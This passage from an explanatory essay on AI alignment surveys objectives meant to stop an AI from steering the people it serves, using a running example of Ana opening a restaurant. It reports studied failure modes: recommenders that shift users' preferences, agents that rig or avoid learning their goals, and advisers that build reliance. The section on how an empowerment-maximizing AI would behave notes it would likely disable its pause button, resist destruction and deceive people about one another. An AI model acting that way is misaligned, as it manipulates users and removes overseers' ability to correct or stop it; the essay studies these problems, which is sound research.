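where Z_ā is what the delicate state would have been under the default. Everything else responds to the action the AI actually takes. This is a path-specific objective because it credits the AI only for effects that travel along permitted paths.

In the diagram, the method cuts every arrow from the AI's actions to the delicate state. It also cuts the arrows from the rest of the world to that state, because otherwise the AI could influence Ana's wishes by changing her surroundings. No path then runs from the AI's actions through the delicate state to the reward, so by the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, the AI has no control incentive on that state.

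Designers can estimate Z_ā by simulating a policy they trust, by applying a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or by assuming the state keeps its current value. The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the AI is considering.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent barges the person into the water and collects the 10. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and freeze it, barging no longer makes the short way pay, so the agent goes round. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way after all. (Neither objective gives it a reason to help them out.)

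### An experiment with drifting tastes

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender system that David Krueger and others had designed, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew slightly more interested in whatever topic the system showed them, and users who clicked came back more often. Every so often, the simulation replaced the worst-performing recommenders with copies of the best. Under ordinary training, the recommenders gradually attracted predictable users and made them more predictable.

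The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy. Loyalty kept changing at about the same rate, as intended.

But preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender causes more, since it keeps showing people the topics they already like. Removing the incentive wasn't enough to protect these preferences because they weren't stable. Similarly, an AI that suggests recipes to Ana every morning will probably change her taste, even if it gains nothing by doing so.

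Farquhar and colleagues say that a single example can prove a system unstable, but that proving stability is hard. Stability is a matter of degree, and showing it depends on evidence about how the system behaves. They think political preferences may be fairly stable because those preferences already withstand pressure from many sides. That is less reassuring when Ana listens to the same adviser every day and that adviser has few competitors.

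Measuring the score is difficult too. Experiments can't identify path-specific effects of this kind, except over a single time step. The score combines the street the AI found for Ana with the wishes she would have had if the AI had left her alone, and an experiment can put her in only one of those histories. Designers can calculate the score in a simulation, where they can copy a value from one run into another, or make further assumptions about how the two histories are related. They would also need some way to observe her wishes. And someone has to decide which parts of her life are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

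### Two menus and two streets

This example applies the method to Ana, who can cook a cautious menu or a bold one, on a quiet street or a busy one. She succeeds only with a cautious menu on a quiet street or a bold menu on a busy one. Left alone, she would open with a cautious menu on a busy street and fail. The AI can move her to a quiet street, talk her into a bold menu, do both, or leave her alone, which is the default action. A success scores 1 and a failure 0.

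| What the AI does | What happens | Ordinary score | Score with her menu held at the default | Score with the street held at the default | Score with both held at the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | Cautious on busy: fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves her to a quiet street | Cautious on quiet: succeeds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Talks her into a bold menu | Bold on busy: succeeds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
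| Does both | Bold on quiet: fails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the designers cut the paths through Ana's mind, so that the score always assumes a cautious menu. The AI earns 1 by changing the street to fit her, much as Temp's helper made the room fit the thermometer. If they cut the paths through her circumstances instead, the score always assumes a busy street, and the AI earns 1 by changing her mind. If they cut both, every action scores 0, so the AI has no incentive to steer her or to help her.

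The bottom row shows a further problem. If the AI does both, Ana ends up with a bold menu on a quiet street, and her restaurant closes. But the score is calculated with her menu held at the default, as if she were still cooking cautiously, so the outcome counts as a success. The AI therefore has no reason to prefer the action that keeps her restaurant open to the one that closes it. A path-specific objective ignores part of what happens by design, and here that part decides whether she succeeds.

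These scores follow the definition in *Path-Specific Objectives*, which measures an action's effect relative to the default. The default scores 0 here, so subtracting it changes nothing. The example assumes that the street doesn't influence the menu. If a busy street made Ana bolder, the method would still score her menu as cautious, because it cuts the arrows to her wishes from both the street and the AI.

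Designers might do better to separate Ana's skills from her wishes. The objective could count the effects the AI has through her skills, while holding her wishes and circumstances at the default. As with the fixed test of her ability, the AI would then gain by teaching her but not by influencing which shops she hears about.

This is close to what the designers wanted, but skills and wishes are hard to separate. Someone who learns which dishes make money may start wanting to cook them. The AI could also forecast which shop Ana would choose if left alone and teach her only the decisions that would work there. A secret draw of streets would prevent this too, but the AI would still gain nothing by warning her that the shop she wants is a bad one.

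### Honest advice takes the same path

A true set of accounts and a doctored one can both change Ana's menu by changing what she believes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes this problem precise with the case of a person who watches an AI's conduct and can veto what it does. A trustworthy AI influences the veto by behaving well where the person can see it, while a manipulative AI does so by controlling what the person sees. The test for a control incentive gives the same answer for both, because in each case a path runs from the AI's policy through the person's observations to the outcome.

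The paper concludes that a goal concerned with people's welfare won't remove the incentive to control what they observe, unless the goal also includes accurate observation or informed decisions for their own sake. In Ana's case, cutting every path through her beliefs would remove the AI's incentive to give honest advice along with its incentive to lie. To permit only the honest advice, the designers have to define honesty themselves, because honest advice and lies follow the same arrows.

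*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. So if designers cut the path through Ana's wishes, the AI may still change them, but not intentionally. This answers part of Waller's worry about planners who intend what another person does. But an AI rewarded for coaching Ana to success still intends her to succeed.

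### Learning the goal from Ana

The designers might let Ana choose the goal and reward the AI when she achieves it. The AI then has to learn her goal while already working towards it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents in this position, and calls a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change, on average, which reward function the process ends up with. In Ana's case, the AI could rig the goal rather than her success, by steering the learning process towards a goal that is easier to meet.

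In their running example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent and adopting the answer. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If instead each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, asking either one gives a 50% chance of each career. The child can't make either career more likely by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable.

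A stricter standard is that the learning process be uninfluenceable, meaning that what the agent learns depends only on facts about the world that its actions can't change. The child's process meets this standard if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals what they both think. If the parents might disagree, the child can influence the answer by choosing whom to ask.

A chess example shows why making a process unriggable doesn't remove the incentive to steer. A coin toss decides which colour an agent will play, and the agent's goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals, so that it will want the other colour to win. Each goal has a 50% chance either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps them, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Armstrong and colleagues also proved that if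 the set of possible environments is rich enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards.

Riggable learning can make an agent avoid finding out what it should do. In one simulation, both parents would always say "doctor", and the agent had every chance to learn this in training. It asked neither parent and went straight for the banker's money. Because it hadn't asked, it counted the two careers as equally likely to be right, which gave it a score of 4.9. Its score was −0.1 under the reward function its mother would have given it.

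Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process. If designers tell an agent to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the goal itself. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had they never switched the agent on, writing a new note doesn't change its goal. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a special case of their method, in which the process that sets the goal is the delicate state.

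The AI's designers could similarly define Ana's aim as whatever she would have set out to achieve if the AI had never contacted her. The AI would then get no reward for talking her into a Saturday counter. But it could still pick her street, because this definition protects only her goal, not how she reaches it. The AI would also have to ignore Ana if three months in the kitchen convinced her that she would rather teach cookery.

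*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls the underlying danger reward lock-in. In the paper's example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he will come to like if he sees them. An AI that scores his satisfaction by his preferences at each moment converts him despite his initial dislike, because he will be easy to please afterwards. An AI that always judges by his initial preferences leaves him alone if he starts out as a sceptic, but feeds him conspiracy theories for ever if he starts out as a believer.

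They compared eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either allowed influence the person might not want or was so cautious that the best policy was often to do nothing, as in the last column of Ana's table. Ana also can't solve this simply by keeping the right to correct the AI as she goes. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

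### Small pushes in one direction

Influence can build up even when an AI isn't trying to exert any. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, simulated a person who chose 10,000 times among four options that were equally good in the long run. The value the person placed on each option drifted at random, but without an AI the person still chose all four regularly. They then added an AI that recommended whichever option it thought the person valued most. Each recommendation raised that option's value by 1/200 of the size of the random drift, and the person increasingly chose a single option.

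Such a small nudge can matter because it keeps pushing the same way. Ten thousand nudges towards one option add up to 50 random steps, which is significant because ten thousand random steps mostly cancel out and typically leave an option only about 100 steps from where it started. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people's values and that nothing pushes back, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real life. But the AI in it is truthful and has no plan to change anyone, which makes it a good example of an unstable state.

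The researchers also tried freezing the AI's picture of the person's values at the start, much as Everitt and colleagues proposed for the recommender. The paper reports that this partly reduced the loss of options, but the online summary, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, describes the results as similar to those without freezing. A hard limit on how far the AI could lower an option's value preserved all four options better, though Mitelut and colleagues admit that this result is trivial.

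Their general proposal is to score people's agency separately from everything else the AI pursues. They define agency as the total value of the goals open to a person, counting only goals that serve the person's well-being and taking into account whether the person could achieve them. (It is a relative of empowerment, which ignores how good the goals are.) To stop gains on one goal from excusing the loss of another, they weight each goal when scoring an action:

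K = Σ wᵢ · f(gᵢ after the action)

Here f is a goal's value. The weight wᵢ is 1 if the goal has kept or gained value and a penalty factor ζᵢ if it has lost value.

As written, the formula fails in the case that matters most. Suppose running a restaurant and running a catering firm are each worth 5 to Ana, so her total is 10. The AI could raise the restaurant's value to 12 by permanently closing off catering. The new total is 12 + ζ × 0 = 12 for any penalty factor ζ, so the AI closes off catering. Subtracting a fixed amount for every goal that loses value would come closer to the intended effect. The designers would then have to decide how large that amount should be, and whether it should apply when the AI talks Ana out of a hopeless plan.

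A commenter on the summary objects that wanting options is a human value, so an AI that learned human values would respect it anyway. The reply is that human values are flexible, and that agency needs priority because optimization will otherwise erode it along with other human values. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also assume that AI systems will shape what people want. They would govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it, so that people's values change in ways they endorse on reflection and manipulation stays within limits.

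### Limits on the relationship

Recent work has also studied limits on how an AI operates rather than on what its objective contains. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which an agent optimizes one step at a time and relies on an overseer's approval to account for long-term consequences. Using the same path criterion, it proves that such an agent has no control incentive on later states when choosing an action, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one on all of them. In Ana's case, much would depend on the overseer, because one who approved of well-timed hints about vacant shops would bring the steering back.

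Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice and earns a reward for the user's approval. The user follows the advice a fraction ε of the time. In each round, the AI can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user rely on it more. Reliance then changes according to

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

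where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. A user who relies on the AI more also gives it higher approval later, so building reliance is an investment.

In Oberman's worked example, a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 now. Starting from no reliance, it also raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. Each round counts 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains total about 0.097, so the AI just answers. In a session of 16, they total about 0.102, so it builds reliance. Wiping the AI's influence every 15 rounds would therefore remove the incentive without changing the objective.

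A cap on ε instead limits how much the AI can take away from what the user could otherwise guarantee for themselves, but the AI may still gain by building reliance up to the cap. Neither safeguard restores what the user has already lost to past steering. The model also omits changes in what the user wants, which Oberman leaves to future work.

Both safeguards work best against an AI that needs a long relationship to steer someone. They would help stop Ana from becoming dependent on her AI. But an AI rewarded for her success could mention the right vacant shop in the first round, and if she leased it, a later reset would not undo the lease.

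## Is it safer to aim at people's power than at their success?

An AI rewarded for the success of Ana's restaurant will usually have some incentive to influence which shops she hears about. Designers could instead reward the AI for how much Ana is able to achieve, whatever she decides to do. The AI would then gain nothing by getting her to open a restaurant instead of a bakery or a language school. Like Yudkowsky's general rules, this objective would help people pursue their own purposes, but it would also let the AI help Ana in particular.

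### Measuring what a person can bring about

The usual measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It treats the world as a communication channel, with a person's actions going in and a later state coming out. The person's empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E(s) = max over p(a₁…a_T) of I(a₁…a_T ; s_T | s)

Here s is the current state, s_T is the state T steps later, and I is mutual information, the number of bits of information the later state provides about the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the available actions. If Ana could bring about any one of eight futures with certainty, her empowerment would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but it would be 0 if the same eight futures came up at random whatever she did.

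Researchers had already proposed empowerment for companions in computer games. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) applied it to assisting real people, the first successful attempt they knew of. They describe a person whose way down a corridor is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, but Du and colleagues wanted one that would move the objects and let the person walk.

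In one simulation, blocks surrounded a person on all four sides. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal, treating every space as a possibility, succeeded in only half the trials. It sometimes pushed a block onto the goal, and the person then waited beside it forever. An assistant that maximized empowerment succeeded every time, though people took about twice as many steps. When the goal-inferring assistant had only two candidate goals, one of them correct, it was as reliable as the empowerment assistant and quicker.

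Du and colleagues then had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could alter their controls. The copilot earned a reward for landing on a target it couldn't see, and one version also earned a small bonus based on a rough measure of empowerment. The bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%, mostly by steadying the craft. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered.

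Hovering keeps a pilot's options open even when the pilot wants to land. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) proves that over a long enough horizon, empowerment sets a lower limit on people's average success at their goals. The proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, but a particular person may want something that narrows their options. The paper's example is a family that has a child and can no longer travel as freely. Signing a three-year lease would also narrow Ana's options, and an AI that valued them too highly might keep finding reasons for her to wait.

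### Power as the ability to reach goals

Channel capacity takes no account of people's goals or of the mistakes they make in pursuing them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace it with a measure that does. They start with a set of goals the person might have, and define each goal as a set of states in which the person has attained it. The AI doesn't try to guess which goal is the real one. For every goal g, it calculates how well the person would do if g were what they wanted:

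C(g) = 1 if the current state attains g

C(g) = γ · E[C(g) in the next state] otherwise, or 0 if there is no next state

C(g) is the person's goal-attainment capability. The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so C(g) is the probability of attaining g, reduced for delay. The expectation depends on what the AI will do and on a model of what the person would do if they wanted g. The person's individual power, in bits, is then

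I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summing over all possible goals

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options over uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 by imagining k possible goals, exactly one of which will come about. If Ana can choose which, her power is log₂ k for any ζ. If the same goal comes about whatever she does, her power is 0. If chance gives each goal a probability of 1/k whatever she does, her power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They treat the last case as the reverse of the first, with "nature" holding all the power instead of Ana, so her power should be −log₂ k, which requires ζ = 2. The same value also simplifies the formula that connects their measure to channel capacity. Both arguments rest on mathematical neatness and don't establish how much people care about reliability.

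To combine several people's power, they use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summing over people

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. Suppose ξ = 1, and Ana and her sister have one bit each. The two terms are ½ and ½, so P is 0. If the AI takes away Ana's last choice, her term rises to 1, and P falls below 0 however much power the sister gains. In general, the formula protects one person's last bit against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who also start with one bit. Protecting Ana from the interests of a million such people would take a ξ of about 20.

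A final step combines P across time and chance, again with a penalty for unevenness. The AI then maximizes the result softly, choosing better actions more often but not always the best one. Heitzig and Potham want this restraint because their measure will almost certainly miss something important about power.

### Eight goals

Suppose Ana might want any one of eight things, such as a restaurant, a bakery or a language school. The table applies the formula for individual power with ζ = 2 and no discounting. The figures are illustrative. Each chance is Ana's chance of achieving a goal if she has it, and bold marks the highest score.

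| Policy | Her chance of attaining each goal | Sum of C² | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Ana alone | 0.20 for all eight | 0.32 | −1.64 |
| Secure the restaurant and close off the other seven goals | 0.95 for one, 0 for seven | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| Secure the restaurant and leave the other seven goals alone | 0.95 for one, 0.20 for seven | 1.18 | 0.24 |
| Coach her in skills that help with all eight | 0.50 for all eight | 2.00 | 1.00 |
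| Wait until she picks a goal, then arrange circumstances in which she will succeed | 0.95 for all eight | 7.22 | 2.85 |
| Grant whichever goal she names | 1 for all eight | 8.00 | **3.00** |

(Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to attain some goal, which keeps power from going negative. They drop this requirement in one of their own toy cases, as the table does. Restoring it with a goal of keeping things as they are would add 1 to every sum and leave the order unchanged.)

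Steering Ana towards the restaurant now scores worse than coaching her, and closing off her alternatives scores worse still. This objective therefore improves on every one that names the restaurant, but the ranking depends on ζ. With ζ = 4, securing the restaurant and leaving her other options unchanged would beat coaching, because a strong enough preference for reliability favours one nearly certain option over eight with even chances.

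But a machine that simply grants Ana's requests scores far above the coach. Klyubin's measure ranks them the same way, with 3 bits for the machine and 1.5 for the coach if all failures look alike. The problem of arranged success also returns. The AI's score no longer depends on which goal Ana picks, but once she has picked one, the AI can raise its score by finding her the street and year in which she can't easily fail.

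Heitzig and Potham's axioms give no extra weight to success that people earn themselves. Under the first axiom, consequentialism, C(g) depends only on the probabilities of trajectories, which are sequences of states with no separate record of who did what. Their final formula uses even less information, just the chance of reaching a state in g and the time it takes. The goal "my restaurant is open" is therefore met whether Ana built the business or the AI gave it to her.

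In an appendix, they describe something very like the granting machine. An AI has k buttons and can label each with a plan it commits to carrying out. It chooses the k plans that together best cover the person's possible goals, and the person presses whichever button suits them. With eight buttons and a capable enough AI, Ana has 3 bits of power even if she never learns to cook.

She doesn't have to press a button, and a standing offer she never uses might leave her success her own, like the swimming instructor's unused pole. But once the machine can grant all eight goals, every C is 1 and lessons can't raise her power, so the AI has no reason to teach her bookkeeping, even if she would rather learn it.

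A second appendix offers a partial remedy by making the AI assume that it may break down. Suppose it expects a 50% chance of failing before Ana names a goal, leaving her with only her own abilities. Her chance of attaining each goal is then 0.60 with the machine alone, for a power of 1.53 bits. If the AI has also coached her, her chance is 0.75 and her power is 2.17 bits. Teaching is now worthwhile as insurance, but while the AI works, it still delivers whatever she asks for.

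### How such an AI would behave

Several of the behaviours that Heitzig and Potham derive would suit Ana well. Their AI limits how many options it offers, because people who face too many often pick the wrong one. If a parameter β describes how reliably someone picks the option they want, the best number of options is about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, Ana would see about six of a hundred vacant shops and would pick the one she wanted about 60% of the time. The formula determines how many shops she would see, but not which ones.

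The AI also asks for confirmation before it obeys. In a model where people give the wrong order 10% of the time and discount each step by 1%, asking once raises the discounted chance that they get what they meant from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because people also make mistakes when confirming. The AI eventually obeys, since Ana has no power to sign a lease if it never lets her. That result assumes that the AI's objective includes only her current power. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the work, Heitzig and Potham (2025) found that more patient AIs ask more often, partly because an unsigned lease leaves her with a choice for longer.

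The AI makes binding commitments too, because people plan better when they know how it will react. The 2025 version encourages this by having the AI assume that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. The same paper tested the objective on a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing the goal.

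Less reassuringly, the AI will probably stop people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. It will usually let them pause it, but not if it expects them to do so often or if they would lose a lot of power during the pause. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI running and 90 without it. The AI leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven opportunities. A more useful AI would have more reason to disable the button.

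The AI might also deceive people about one another. Suppose Ana and the shopkeeper next door would each pay half the cost of lighting their street, but only if they expected the other to pay. The AI could increase both people's power by telling each that the other had already agreed. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing differences between how people expect others to behave and how the AI expects those others to behave.

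### When one person's power costs another's

Power often depends on things that people have to share. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) scaled up the training of agents that maximize their own empowerment. Most researchers had studied empowerment only in very small worlds. The agents gathered resources and changed their surroundings, and in the survival game Crafter they built a house. An AI that maximized Ana's power could likewise collect money and premises for her, including some that other people would have used.

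Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured such losses in 400 randomly generated 5×5 grids. Each grid contained a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes out of the user's way or into the bystander's. The user and bystander each headed for a goal and got a new one whenever they reached it. One kind of assistant maximized the user's empowerment, and another tried to infer the user's goal. Neither was rewarded for helping the bystander. The table shows the share of grids in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

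| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stopped on the bystander's goal or in a narrow gap. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The goal-inferring assistants froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that those assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise, whereas the empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, which gave the assistant less reason to interfere.

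An assistant that aimed at a person's power therefore did less damage than one that aimed at a goal, at least when it had the most control. It still did damage in more than a quarter of the grids. These figures compare bystanders' power with what they had under a random assistant, which can free a trapped bystander by moving boxes, so some bystanders counted as losing power may have been no worse off than with no assistant. The measurements also looked only three steps ahead.

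Ana's AI could increase her options by buying the rival café on the corner and closing it. An objective that covered only her power would ignore the effect on that café's owner. Yang and colleagues tried an objective that added a bystander's empowerment to the user's. In 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But users earned significantly less reward.

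An AI that maximizes a simple sum could also ruin one person to benefit another. If Ana and the café owner have 2 bits each, the total is 4, and the AI could raise it to 5 by giving Ana 5 bits and leaving the owner with none. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1, that trade would lower P from 1 to about −0.04, so the AI would reject it. But to use the formula, the AI needs a model of everyone it might affect, and its designers have to decide who counts.

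### The model of Ana

The sum covers every goal Ana might have, so changing her actual goal doesn't change her score. The AI therefore has no incentive to make her content with a Saturday counter, and designers don't need a path-specific objective to remove such an incentive.

But C(g) depends on what Ana would do if she wanted g, and the AI can change that by teaching her or by getting her to use the machine. If she refuses all help on principle, she has a 0.20 chance of achieving each goal and −1.64 bits of power, which rises to 3 bits if the AI talks her out of the principle. An AI that maximized her power would therefore have a strong incentive to wear down the attitude that makes her want to earn her success.

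The AI also has to predict Ana's behaviour correctly. Suppose it wrongly predicts that reading a leaflet gives her a 0.90 chance of achieving each goal. Her calculated power is then 2.70 bits, which makes the leaflet look far more valuable than months of coaching. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of people, and they call for independent teams to try to break the approach. An AI that trained its own model of Ana would be especially worrying, because it could raise its score by becoming more optimistic about her.

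### Which goals count

The way designers list the possible goals can bring back the incentive to steer. Suppose they divide "run a restaurant" into ten goals, one for each cuisine, and leave the other seven goals as they were. The AI could give Ana a 0.95 chance of achieving each restaurant goal and leave her chance at each of the others at 0.20, for a power of 3.22 bits. Coaching her to a 0.50 chance at each of the seventeen goals would give only 2.09 bits. The AI now favours restaurants because the list describes them in more detail, even though nothing about Ana has changed.

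Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest deriving the goals from the AI's model of the world. In the simplest version, every possible state is a goal, and in a more general one, every possible continuation of the current history is. This removes the hand-written list, but the count then depends on how finely the model divides the world. A model that distinguished the colours of restaurant napkins but not the subjects taught at a language school would give restaurants more weight.

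Defining goals over histories would also let designers include what Ana originally asked for, by adding a second version of each of the eight goals, such as "my restaurant is open, and I did it myself". The table shows the effect, again with illustrative figures and ζ = 2.

| Policy | Chance of each plain goal | Chance of each "I did it myself" goal | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant whatever she names | 1 | 0 | 3.00 |
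| Coach her for everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Grant the plain goals, and coach her for the others | 1 | 0.50 | 3.32 |
| Grant the plain goals, and arrange her success in the others | 1 | 0.95, if arranged success counts | **3.93** |

The third policy is attractive because it lets Ana decide which kind of help to ask for. If she wants a restaurant and doesn't care how she gets it, the AI gives her one. If she wants to earn it, the AI teaches her. No objective that fixes the restaurant as the goal gives her that choice.

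The fourth policy scores even higher if "I did it myself" includes success the AI arranged. If the phrase excludes arranged success, the policy scores only 3 bits and the AI goes back to coaching. To exclude it, the designers have to define "myself" precisely enough to rule out the shop among the fussy diners but not the bookkeeping lessons. They need the same authorship condition as before, but for eight goals instead of one.
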